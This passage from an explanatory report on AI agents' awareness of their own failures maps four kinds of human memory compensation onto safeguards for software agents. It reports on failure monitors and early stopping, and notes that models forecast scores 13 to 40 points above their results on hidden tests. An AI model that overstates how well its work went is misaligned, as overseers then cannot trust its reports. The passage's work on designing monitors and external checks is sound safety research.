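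Repeated attempts are still essential for measuring emergent awareness, since comparisons within a task need at least one success and one failure. If a model solves a task with probability q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r attempts is 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. For a task it solves 90% of the time, that is 41% with five attempts and 65% with ten. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed two collections of runs with ten attempts per task, in which 35% and 41% of tasks had mixed results. In an evaluation with 100 tasks, perhaps 40 would therefore provide evidence about monitoring.

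### Choosing safeguards with Crosson's four compensations

Crosson and colleagues linked each kind of awareness deficit to the compensations a patient can use, and sorted those compensations into four types by what triggers them. The table shows how each type applies to the woman with a failing memory who needs to buy six things, and to a software agent.

| Compensation | Trigger | The shopper | The agent |
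| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anticipatory | Expecting a problem | Writes a list today because she expects to forget | Passes on a task it expects to fail |
| Recognition | Noticing a problem | Phones home when she can't recall the last two items | Stops or undoes a change when it notices an error |
| Situational | Being in a certain kind of situation | Writes a list every time she shops | Runs the tests before every submission |
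| External | Another person or the surroundings | Her husband hands her a list | A separate program or a person checks the work |

Anticipatory compensation requires accurate predictions, recognition compensation requires noticing errors, and external compensation doesn't depend on the agent's self-assessment. For situational compensation, a patient usually needs standing self-knowledge to adopt the habit, since someone who believes her memory is fine has no reason to write lists. An agent's developer can write the habit as a rule, so the agent only has to recognise the situation and follow the rule. This safeguard can therefore work even if the agent scores poorly on all four measurements.

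If a model's general claims about itself are wrong, developers should base its permissions on its measured record rather than its description of itself. If its predictions fail, it shouldn't choose its own tasks. A predictor based on difficulty can still send hard tasks to a stronger model, and the agent can still catch errors as it works if its monitoring is sound. If a new session returns to the old estimates after feedback, developers can save the results and add them to the context each time, as an equivalent of the husband's list.

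An agent's doubts are a bad reason to abandon an attempt when monitoring fails. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that stopping runs early under a fixed budget helps only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. Deciding in advance how much computing to allocate to each task worked better than stopping runs.

Srinivasan and colleagues found much the same when they used recorded runs to simulate restarting the least promising half of attempts. One agent solved 28.7% of tasks when every attempt continued and 20.7% with restarts, partly because restarting discards the work already done. The predictions came mostly from separate monitors trained to predict failure, not from the agents themselves, but an agent's stated doubt would have to meet the same standard. Fixed limits on time and spending, and backups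 that make changes reversible, still work when the agent can't tell that it is failing.

An agent that can't review its work reliably may still have anticipatory and recognition compensation intact, but neither can establish whether finished work is correct. Routine tests help if they cover what matters. In *OWE-Bench*, the models' average forecasts were 13 to 40 points above their average scores on the hidden cases, even though the prompt had told them how these cases differed from the development cases. The final check should therefore include tests that the agent hasn't seen.

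Asking more models is a weaker external check than it seems. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the three models' predictions before the work fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. Reviewers told to look for bugs agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.
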